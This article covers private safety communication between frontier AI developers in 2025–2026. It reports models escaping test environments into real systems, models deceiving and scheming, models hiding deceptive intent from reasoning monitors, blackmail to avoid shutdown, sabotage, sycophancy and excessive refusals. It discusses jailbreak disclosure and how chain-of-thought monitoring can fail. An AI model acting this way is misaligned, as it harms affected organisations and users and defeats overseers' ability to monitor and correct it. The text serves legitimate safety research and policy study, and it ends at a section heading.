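# Private Safety Communication Between Frontier AI Developers and Its Limits

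## What the private channels are and what passes through them

Private safety communication between frontier AI developers is the exchange of warnings, test results and proposals, out of public view, between competing companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 these companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was formerly called xAI and by October had changed its name again to SpaceXSI, as *Introducing the SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) shows. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax compete with these companies from China.

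These companies have reason to talk because their models tend to fail in the same ways. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak does this consistently across many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques. Some jailbreaks work on more than one company's models, so the first developer to learn of one may know of an urgent problem in its competitors' products.

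Weaknesses in how companies test their models also recur. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which a version of its model Claude had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw, whereas a misconfiguration had left Anthropic's test machines online.

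An accident at one company also changes conditions for the rest. After the Hugging Face breach, Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Common Dreams, called for regulation of frontier models in general, not just OpenAI's. On 29 September, leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's language on models that break into outside systems followed disclosures by three of the signatories, yet all six accepted it. Many employees see a common problem too. In July, more than 1,200 people at the leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

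### Informal channels and degrees of formality

An informal channel is contact between developers that is closed to outsiders and carries no enforceable duty to share anything. Anthropic's account of its July incidents reached every rival, but it was not informal communication in this sense because anyone could read it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which grades companies on promises they made in 2023, similarly counts information shared with other companies only if it goes beyond what is already public. A channel with lawyers, secure servers and signatures is still informal if a member can withhold information without breaking an obligation.

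The least formal channel is a call between two researchers. Suppose a security engineer finds a prompt that defeats her own company's safeguards, sees that it also works on a rival's public model, and calls someone she knows there. The call is voluntary and need not leave a record, and such calls rarely become public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a similar experience as outside testers. Developers often gave them no clear way to reach the right team, and they had to approach personal contacts before anyone paid attention.

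A firmer channel is an agreed exchange between two firms. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test the alignment of each other's publicly available models (how far the models behave as their makers intend). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the two firms then shared and published the results.

A signed voluntary scheme includes more companies and has standing rules. The main example is a March 2025 agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit. The FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceXAI or any Chinese developers.

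A binding contract lets one company enforce safety terms against another only if it contains those terms. In May 2026 SpaceX leased a data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. In a post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Musk wrote that he had first spent much of a week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they keep Claude "good for humanity". He also claimed a right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Euronews (2026) noted that the press release contained no such condition and that nobody had confirmed that the contract included one. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk later said the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could cancel at 90 days' notice. Earlier reports had described a three-year lease at $1.25 billion a month. A right to cancel at 90 days' notice would give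 SpaceX some leverage even without a safety clause.

A legal duty is the firmest arrangement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report. Such a duty discourages silence, but the report goes to an authority, and competitors may never see it. Companies' own rules do little to ensure that competitors are told. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for its policy on sharing with peers and governments because the policy relied on words like "may" and "aim to". The developer said only that it might "consider" disclosure to outside organisations other than governments.

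### What developers can tell each other

The case for sharing is clearest for flaws in a model's safeguards, because a rival with the same flaw can fix it before an attacker finds it. But the sender has to admit that its own safeguards failed, in a market where developers like to advertise how well their models resist attack. Sharing also leaves a record that might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think fear of this may explain why some companies leave reports unanswered. Confidentiality terms also hinder sharing. Testers who submit jailbreaks to the reward programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers sign agreements that do not clearly allow them to warn a second affected company. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model does allow this.

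Information about attackers and their methods is easier for developers to share, because someone else is to blame. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. According to Anthropic, the purpose was distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Anthropic was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It also benefited itself, because industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms and helped to identify them. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues for pooling such intelligence so that each developer can see attacks that others have already met. The risk is that indicators reveal what a company can detect,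 and if they leak, attackers learn what to change. The case also shows that a competitor can be a threat, so a channel built for some developers may work against others.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A developer that hears of one in a rival's model knows what to look for in its own next model and has less need to guess what the rival's model can do. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines company policies that tie a developer's safeguards to those of its competitors, and warns that a developer can seldom judge a rival's model well. It may wrongly conclude that relaxing its own protections would do no harm. The sender, however, reveals how far it has progressed and perhaps how it did so. The FMF tries to contain that risk by restricting recipients' use of shared information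 to nine purposes, all tied to safety and security, but the recipients' research teams may still remember what a competitor has achieved.

Sharing incidents and near-misses carries more risk for the sender. Other developers can check whether the same thing has happened to them, which is how Anthropic came to search its records in July. But the company that discloses an incident may face regulators, lawsuits and nervous customers. Disclosing a near-miss can seem not worth that risk, since nobody outside the company has yet been harmed and nobody is asking about it.

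Developers probably give up less by sharing testing methods than by sharing anything else. Felstead argues that exchanging them avoids duplicated work and raises the minimum standard across the industry. Smaller developers presumably gain most, since they have the least to spend on tests. The sender still gives away some expensive work and risks a rival training a model to pass the particular test without making it any safer.

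Plans to delay a model are the most delicate information to share. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Every company might prefer that all slow down, yet each does better for itself by pressing on, whatever the others do. A rival that learns of a delay can match it, which would help both, or use the time to take the lead. American companies also fear losing ground to Chinese ones. Investors are paying attention too, as roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. When OpenAI paused some development in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that either OpenAI or Anthropic would give itself enough time before moving on. An agreement between competitors to hold products back also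 raises questions under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition.

The FMF's agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Companies can use it to share information about an incident or a test method that relates to one of these, but not a plan to delay a model, which they would have to discuss some other way.

### Sharing, reporting and response

In its brief of 12 May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum argued that people confuse three activities that should be kept separate. Information sharing is the voluntary, ongoing, two-way exchange of safety information. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has occurred. Incident response is containing an incident and recovering from it.

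| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
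| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams and those affected |

A single accident can call for response, sharing and reporting. Anthropic was responding when it stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and told the affected organisations four days later. Its advice to other developers to search their own records served the purpose of sharing, although it gave the advice in public. Notifying a regulator, if a law required it, would have been reporting.

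The distinction matters most for near-misses. The Forum holds that minor events and early warning signs suit voluntary sharing better than compulsory reports. It argues that companies would tell each other less if joining a private exchange could trigger a duty to report, and that a very broad duty would bury serious cases under trivial ones. Both points are reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and a narrow definition of "incident" leaves more to their discretion. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had found and exploited a weakness in the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before the Hugging Face breach, and that the public heard of it only in August. One could call that an internal near-miss, suited to private sharing between companies, or an incident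 that an authority should have known about immediately.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) separates the activities less firmly. It drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked "information and incident sharing" second in importance among AI security measures and sixth in cost-effectiveness. This single item covers threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons shared among AI companies, wider industry and government. The Forum, by contrast, has no part in mandatory incident reporting, according to slides from a workshop on 14 May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

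### What outsiders can know

Outsiders learn about private channels from company statements, testimony, court papers and leaks, all of which are selective. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) rests on what OpenAI chose to announce on 15 September. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said then that the contact had been going on for several weeks, so the public heard late and from a participant. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* drew on unnamed sources to reveal that the three companies had been discussing a joint standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination. Court papers can contain franker accounts than either announcements or leaks, but they exist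 only where somebody has sued and cover only what the lawsuit is about.

Meserole (2026), who heads the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), told the US Congress in June that the Forum maintains a private channel for information on capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. This testimony establishes that the channel exists, but little more. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* also reports that members have shared all three kinds of information and improved their safeguards as a result, but it gives no number of exchanges and no example that an outsider could check.

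A lack of public evidence therefore proves little. If no warning about a flaw becomes public, companies may not have sent one, or several may have done so and everyone kept it confidential. The public record is probably least complete for routine contact between staff, which nobody announces and few people would bother to leak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much companies use the Frontier Model Forum's channel. The Forum could publish these without revealing any flaws.

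## Contact between researchers and security staff

Nobody appears to have published the full history of a warning from one developer's staff to another's. Accounts from lawyers, outside testers and former employees still make the likely steps fairly clear, and a warning can stall at any of these steps.

### The course of a warning

The security engineer imagined earlier, whose prompt works on both her own company's model and a rival's, may not be free to tell the rival immediately. An exact description of the flaw also shows how to exploit it. Her managers will probably want to fix their own model before anyone outside the company hears about the problem, which leaves the rival unaware until then that its model is vulnerable.

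A researcher who wants to contact a counterpart at another company then needs clearance. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, in-house lawyers worry so much about antitrust law that they feel unable to let technical staff contact counterparts directly, and the prospect of a long review discourages busy researchers from asking. Small companies have fewer lawyers to ask. People who developed a legislative proposal on the subject wrote the article, so they have a reason to stress the law, but they accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep companies apart.

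Whoever reviews the message also worries about trade secrets. A useful warning explains how the sender found the flaw and which safeguard it defeats, and a rival could use this to learn how the safeguard works. If the reviewers remove those details, the rival may not be able to reproduce the problem.

If the lawyers agree, the engineer has to find someone at the rival company who understands the flaw and can get it fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave had trouble finding such a person as outside testers, and a competitor's employee may do no better unless she has a friend there. If that friend works on an unrelated team, the friend can only pass the message on.

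The counterpart has no duty to answer. His lawyers may not want him to accept any confidential material from a competitor. If he acts on the warning, his team has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and find a fix that does not make the model refuse too many legitimate requests. He does not have to tell the sender the result. She could try the prompt on the rival's public model again, but if it fails, the rival may have blocked only that wording. If it still works a month later, she can write again or ask her superiors to contact the rival's management. Publishing the flaw would put pressure on the rival, but it would also inform attackers, and she might lose her job.

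### How staff reach each other

People who change jobs create many of the contacts that such a warning depends on. Three researchers who appear several times below describe their own moves in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of October 2026. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI. Jasmine Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an independent group that studies misbehaviour in AI models, before joining OpenAI. People with such careers know whom to call, but they usually still owe their old employer confidentiality, so these ties probably help more with finding the right person than with learning what a rival knows.

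Conferences and closed workshops let staff meet people they have never worked with. But Just Security reports that, in off-the-record discussions, employees of some leading developers often name their lawyers' caution as a central reason they do not collaborate more.

A researcher who knows nobody at a rival company can write to its security reporting address. Companies generally set up these addresses for ordinary software bugs, and whoever reads the mail may not know what to do with a prompt that makes a model misbehave. An agreed exchange, like the one in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, avoids much of this problem because the companies arrange permission and contacts beforehand.

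Staff at competing companies can also write papers together. This is too slow for dealing with an urgent flaw, but it lets them work out a common view of a problem and put their names to it.

### The joint paper on monitoring written reasoning

The best-known example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, published in July 2025 by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one each at Meta and Amazon. Six more, including Korbak and Wang, were then at the UK AI Security Institute. Most of the others came from universities and independent groups, including Apollo Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The authors included senior people such as Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. None came from xAI or a Chinese developer. All wrote in their own names and not necessarily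 for their employers.

The paper is about models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An automated monitor can read this text and flag signs that a model intends to misbehave. Models have sometimes stated such intentions openly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". They also have little choice about writing out their reasoning on hard tasks. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The monitor can still miss misbehavior, since a model may leave the incriminating part out of the text or may not need to write out its reasoning on an easier task.

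Korbak and colleagues warned that developers could accidentally lose the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning. If training rewards only correct answers, the text may drift from readable English. If it rewards reasoning that looks good, the text may no longer reflect how the model reached its decision. Newer designs might reason internally without writing anything down. If only one developer rejected such a design, it could fall behind, so rivals have reason to discuss the problem.

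The authors recommended that developers develop standard tests of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results when they release a model, and weigh them when deciding what to train and deploy. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to follow during training. The recommendations left plenty of room for judgement. A developer could accept slightly worse monitoring if the same change made the model much better behaved, and the authors cautioned that firm commitments to keep written reasoning in its current form might get in the way of better safety methods.

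Some of the research they wanted soon appeared. In October 2025, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposed measures of whether a reader can follow a model's chain of thought and whether it contains the reasoning that matters. Anyone with a capable language model can apply them using a prompt printed in the paper.

A year later, however, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reported that recent frontier models could do so much without written reasoning that the future of monitoring was in doubt. But in its experiments, training models specifically to be monitorable worked, even on models that had become harder to monitor. It is still unclear whether the gains would last through further training or hold in a model that tries to evade the monitor.

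At OpenAI, Korbak helped look for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the company's Astra-class models. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that monitorability was "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Korbak, Wang and Balesni quote him in their letter, which also describes Balesni's work on commitments between companies to prevent further loss. The joint paper therefore gave staff a shared problem to work on and probably made later contact easier. But OpenAI still built models that were harder to monitor, even though its chief scientist co-wrote the paper.

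### The July 2026 employee statement

The employees' appeal to the US government, "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026), had far more signatories than the joint paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz printed the full statement, which is a few sentences long, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said society might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the government to support an international effort, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

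*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 came from elsewhere. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI staff were missing. He also reproduced a slightly later tally, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Many signatories were senior, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

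OpenAI and Anthropic themselves also endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. The wording let people sign for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate a slowdown to survive, while a colleague who also signed said they were "not in favor of stopping". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, thought the text understated the danger.

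A week later, when the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed it and called for mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), published by his office. He also cited the recent break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it is hard to say how much effect the statement had by itself.

The public list of signatures was also useful to the companies, because each could see that hundreds of people at its competitors shared the same worry. They could not have learned this from a private call between two researchers. However, the signatures did not oblige any employer to act.

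### Safety research that stays inside companies

The joint paper and the statement were public, but companies also do safety research that they never publish. Some people think companies should at least share this research privately with their rivals. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a finding that reaches all of them could prevent a good deal of harm even if nobody else hears of it. Company lawyers and press officers may also approve a private message more readily than a paper, because it is less likely to embarrass the company. Telling five competitors seems plainly better than telling nobody.

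One objection to private sharing is that outsiders cannot test unpublished research. Independent researchers are among the people most likely to find a hidden weakness in a method of monitoring models, and several companies may rely on the method before the weakness is found. Universities, smaller developers and governments also cannot use the research. Private exchange might make these problems worse if companies treat it as a substitute for publication and withhold work they would otherwise have released.

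A private exchange removes most of the difficulty if a company is silent because it fears bad publicity, but does little if the company fears losing a commercial advantage, because competitors are the people it does not want to tell. OpenAI's search for the cause of the drop in monitorability could raise both problems. The answer would help other developers avoid the same drop, but it might also reveal how OpenAI trained its strongest models.

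There is a good case for keeping a working attack private until the affected companies have fixed the flaw. The case is much weaker for a method of measuring monitorability, which becomes more trustworthy as more people try it. Companies can often publish a method while sharing dangerous details only with those who need them. They can also let an outside evaluator see unpublished work in confidence, which gives it some independent scrutiny without revealing it to a competitor. OpenAI tried this with METR in the summer of 2026, and a dispute over contact with METR soon followed.

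### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked METR for an independent audit of the incident. Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Balesni worked on the internal investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 12 September, Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to what employees have. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October.

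OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

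The three researchers gave separate explanations. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, that Korbak made every effort to follow those in force, and that METR's trust depended on close communication.

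Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email, which she said OpenAI had given her for recruiting. She said that when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. Messages from both accounts appeared together in her inbox. She said that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Balesni had been leading the work on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

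On 1 September The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the security concerns it raised. All three denied being the source of the leak and said the article had damaged their efforts to agree with other companies on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They also mentioned rumours about a board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

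Outsiders cannot determine who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and it may have evidence that the three researchers do not mention. Their account is much more detailed, but they gave it in their own defence.

Korbak's case provides little direct evidence about warnings to competitors, because METR does not build frontier models or compete with OpenAI. OpenAI had invited METR in and assigned Korbak to deal with it. Even if he is right about why he lost his job, this does not show that OpenAI punishes people for warning Google or Anthropic. Wang's explanation does not involve outside contact. Balesni's case is the most relevant because his work involved other companies, but OpenAI has not said that it dismissed him for this work.

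The case is still a warning about relying on individual employees. Korbak believed he was doing an assigned job within the rules, and OpenAI evidently disagreed. An employee who calls a friend at a competitor without being assigned to would have even less protection in a similar dispute. Korbak, Wang and Balesni say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. If so, some may decide not to risk sharing a warning they are unsure of, and outsiders won't know it was withheld.

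OpenAI also lost three people with unusually wide contacts, including the joint paper's two lead authors. The three can still call people they know at other companies, but they no longer see what OpenAI's models are doing. Whoever takes over Balesni's work will have to rebuild trust with the other companies.

The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Such rules would help the next person in Korbak's position. A researcher who wanted to warn a competitor would also need to know what she may tell a company that could profit from the information.

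## Tests of each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. They published their findings simultaneously on 27 August. These findings appear to be the most detailed public record of any private safety exchange between frontier developers.

### How the companies arranged the tests

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. The last two are reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering. The GPT models answer directly, and the Claude models could do either. The companies have since replaced all six with much stronger models, so the results have little bearing on current products, but they are still useful evidence of what a rival can find through testing.

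The companies accessed each other's models through an API, an interface that lets software send requests to a model. OpenAI (2025) used the public API, so it could read Claude's replies but could not inspect the model's inner workings. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic left out o3-pro because Anthropic's testing tools did not work well with the interface that model required. GPT-5 had not yet been released.

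Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous requests or answers. If all the filters had been on, they would often have stopped a test before the model could misbehave. The results therefore reflect the behavior each company had trained into its models, and customers using the finished product would have had more protection.

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude. It accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to improve competing products. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

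### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested whether models put a developer's standing instructions ahead of a user's requests. In one test, a model had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to extract it, and o3 and both Claude models scored a perfect 1.000. When a user pressed a model over several turns to break its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3. OpenAI had expected this because its testers had written those prompts by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models.

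To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied clearly more often than the reasoning models. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the apparent failures, staff concluded that most of this gap came from the automated grader, which tended to mark models down for redirecting users to something harmless instead of refusing bluntly.

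The models differed most clearly in how often they gave false answers. OpenAI asked factual questions with web search turned off, and the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of them. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also gave more false ones. In a second test, which used short factual questions, refusals varied by subject. Both Claude models refused about a third of the history questions, but on music questions Sonnet 4 refused 81 percent and Opus 4 refused 62 percent.

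In that second test, the ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If two models are each right half the time they answer, one that answers 90 out of 100 questions gives 45 false answers and one that answers 30 gives 15, but the second also gives 30 fewer correct answers. OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models knew when they were unsure. The similar ratios make this less certain, although the Claude models may have known fewer of the answers. All the models did extremely well once they could search the web.

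OpenAI also tested for scheming, which here meant taking a forbidden action or lying about it afterwards. It had built 13 scenarios with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times per model. One scenario tested whether a model given an impossible programming task would falsely report success. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning turned on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

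The models' written reasoning was perhaps more informative than the scores. When o3 planned to lie, it usually stated the plan openly, whereas Opus 4 often avoided words associated with deception even while deceiving. An automated monitor of the kind Korbak and colleagues hoped to preserve would have had more trouble catching Opus 4's deception. Some models also recognized that they were being tested, which makes it hard to know how they would have behaved otherwise.

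### What Anthropic found

Anthropic concentrated on what models would do in extreme, invented situations. An unofficial summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes the methods. AI agents built on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent investigated each model 50 times, in open-ended sessions of about 100 turns. Staff also wrote scenarios in which a model could do something harmful, such as leak documents or blackmail someone.

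GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini complied much more readily than o3 or the Claude models with plainly harmful requests from simulated users, including some about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. They often did so with little persuasion beyond the request. But IBTimes UK notes that the GPT models had standing instructions that encouraged them to comply. The filters were also relaxed, so conditions were unusually favourable for misuse.

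Models from both companies had a problem with flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Engadget reported it in every model except o3, while the unofficial summary describes some in all of them. In the worst cases, a model first objected to the delusions of a simulated user who seemed mentally unwell, then came to endorse them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.

Anthropic found that o3 wrongly refused in about 4 percent of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 percent for Sonnet 4. OpenAI also found that its rival's model refused too much, though it was measuring refusals to answer factual questions. A likely reason for both results is that developers adjust their models on situations similar to those in their own tests.

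Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if a scenario offered a clear opportunity and a strong enough incentive. The Claude models succeeded more often at secretly sabotaging a task, mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. Anthropic judged o3 better aligned overall than Opus 4, and was not acutely worried about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models.

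These tests probably put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, because Claude did much of the scoring and most of the tests ran on software that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its API. The good result for o3 is therefore more convincing than the poor results for OpenAI's other models.

### What a rival can find and what it misses

A company's own tests cover the dangers its staff have thought of. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, said that designing test scenarios involves so many choices that "no single research team can explore the full space" of ideas. Felstead recommends joint testing to compensate for individual developers' blind spots. OpenAI welcomed Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and conversations about spirituality, which OpenAI had given less priority.

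A developer's own tests can miss serious problems. After versions of Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Nobody knows whether a competitor's tests would have caught it. The 2025 exercise gives only modest reason to think so, since OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on.

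A rival's tests can also have blind spots. OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for situations in which its own smaller reasoning models misbehaved, and Claude may misbehave in different ones. Running the same scenario on several companies' models is still useful because it shows whether a fault is specific to one developer's models or shared, as blackmail turned out to be.

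The most important gap in the 2025 tests was that they covered only models the public was already using. A warning is most useful before release, when a developer can still retrain the model or hold it back. Access through an API also reveals little about training, so a tester cannot tell whether a model behaves well because it is safe or because its developer trained it on similar tests.

A rival also cannot see how a company uses its models internally. No test of OpenAI's public models would have revealed that its agents had breached the company's testing infrastructure.

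A company might also want to keep a bad result out of a rival's report. This problem has already come up with independent testers. *OpenAI e Anthropic querem controlar relatórios de segurança da IA* (Antonelli, 2026) describes talks about OpenAI's and Anthropic's control over safety reports, and evaluators' warnings that such control could threaten the evaluators' independence. A competitor can resist pressure better than a small evaluator can, because it has money and does not depend on the other company for work. But when two companies test each other, both have a reason to be lenient.

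Tests on more capable models also need closer supervision. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) blamed some of that summer's incidents partly on developers and outside testers not fully agreeing on procedures and safeguards. The 2025 scenarios were simulations that could do little damage. If a company tested a rival's 2026 model on hacking, the companies would first have to agree on who was responsible for containing it.

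### The decision to publish

The two companies could have learned almost as much from a private exchange, but outsiders would have learned very little, perhaps only that the tests took place and that both sides found them useful. Because the companies published their results, readers found out that Anthropic considered a competitor's model better aligned than its own flagship, and that GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, would help with very dangerous requests when some safeguards were off.

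Publication also let readers judge the methods. They could see that Claude had scored much of Anthropic's work and that OpenAI's grader had made many mistakes. Anthropic also published its test materials and later released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test situations for other models. Anyone can use Petri, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's shared evaluation resources mainly serve its members.

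Some signs suggest that the prospect of publication softened the reports. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, between the tests and the release of the results, and it followed several criticisms of its older models with assurances that GPT-5 was better. The criticisms therefore concerned models that OpenAI was already replacing. OpenAI also asked readers not to make "sweeping claims" based on the results, which was reasonable because the tests were so artificial, but also convenient for both companies. OpenAI did not say in its report whether Anthropic had seen a draft or asked for changes.

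OpenAI and Anthropic each published the most embarrassing findings about the other's models, as well as results in which their own models did worse. OpenAI printed examples of the grader's errors so that readers could check whether its generous reading of Claude's jailbreak scores was justified. It also used its existing internal tests with few changes, which left little room to design easier ones. The expectation of publication probably affected the wording of the reports more than the tests. It may even have made the work more careful, since the company being tested would read the report and could object in public.

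Publishing carries some risk of helping attackers. OpenAI printed several prompts that had got past the models' safeguards, most of them fairly mild. A report on models that can break into company networks would have to leave out much more.

### Attempts at a second round

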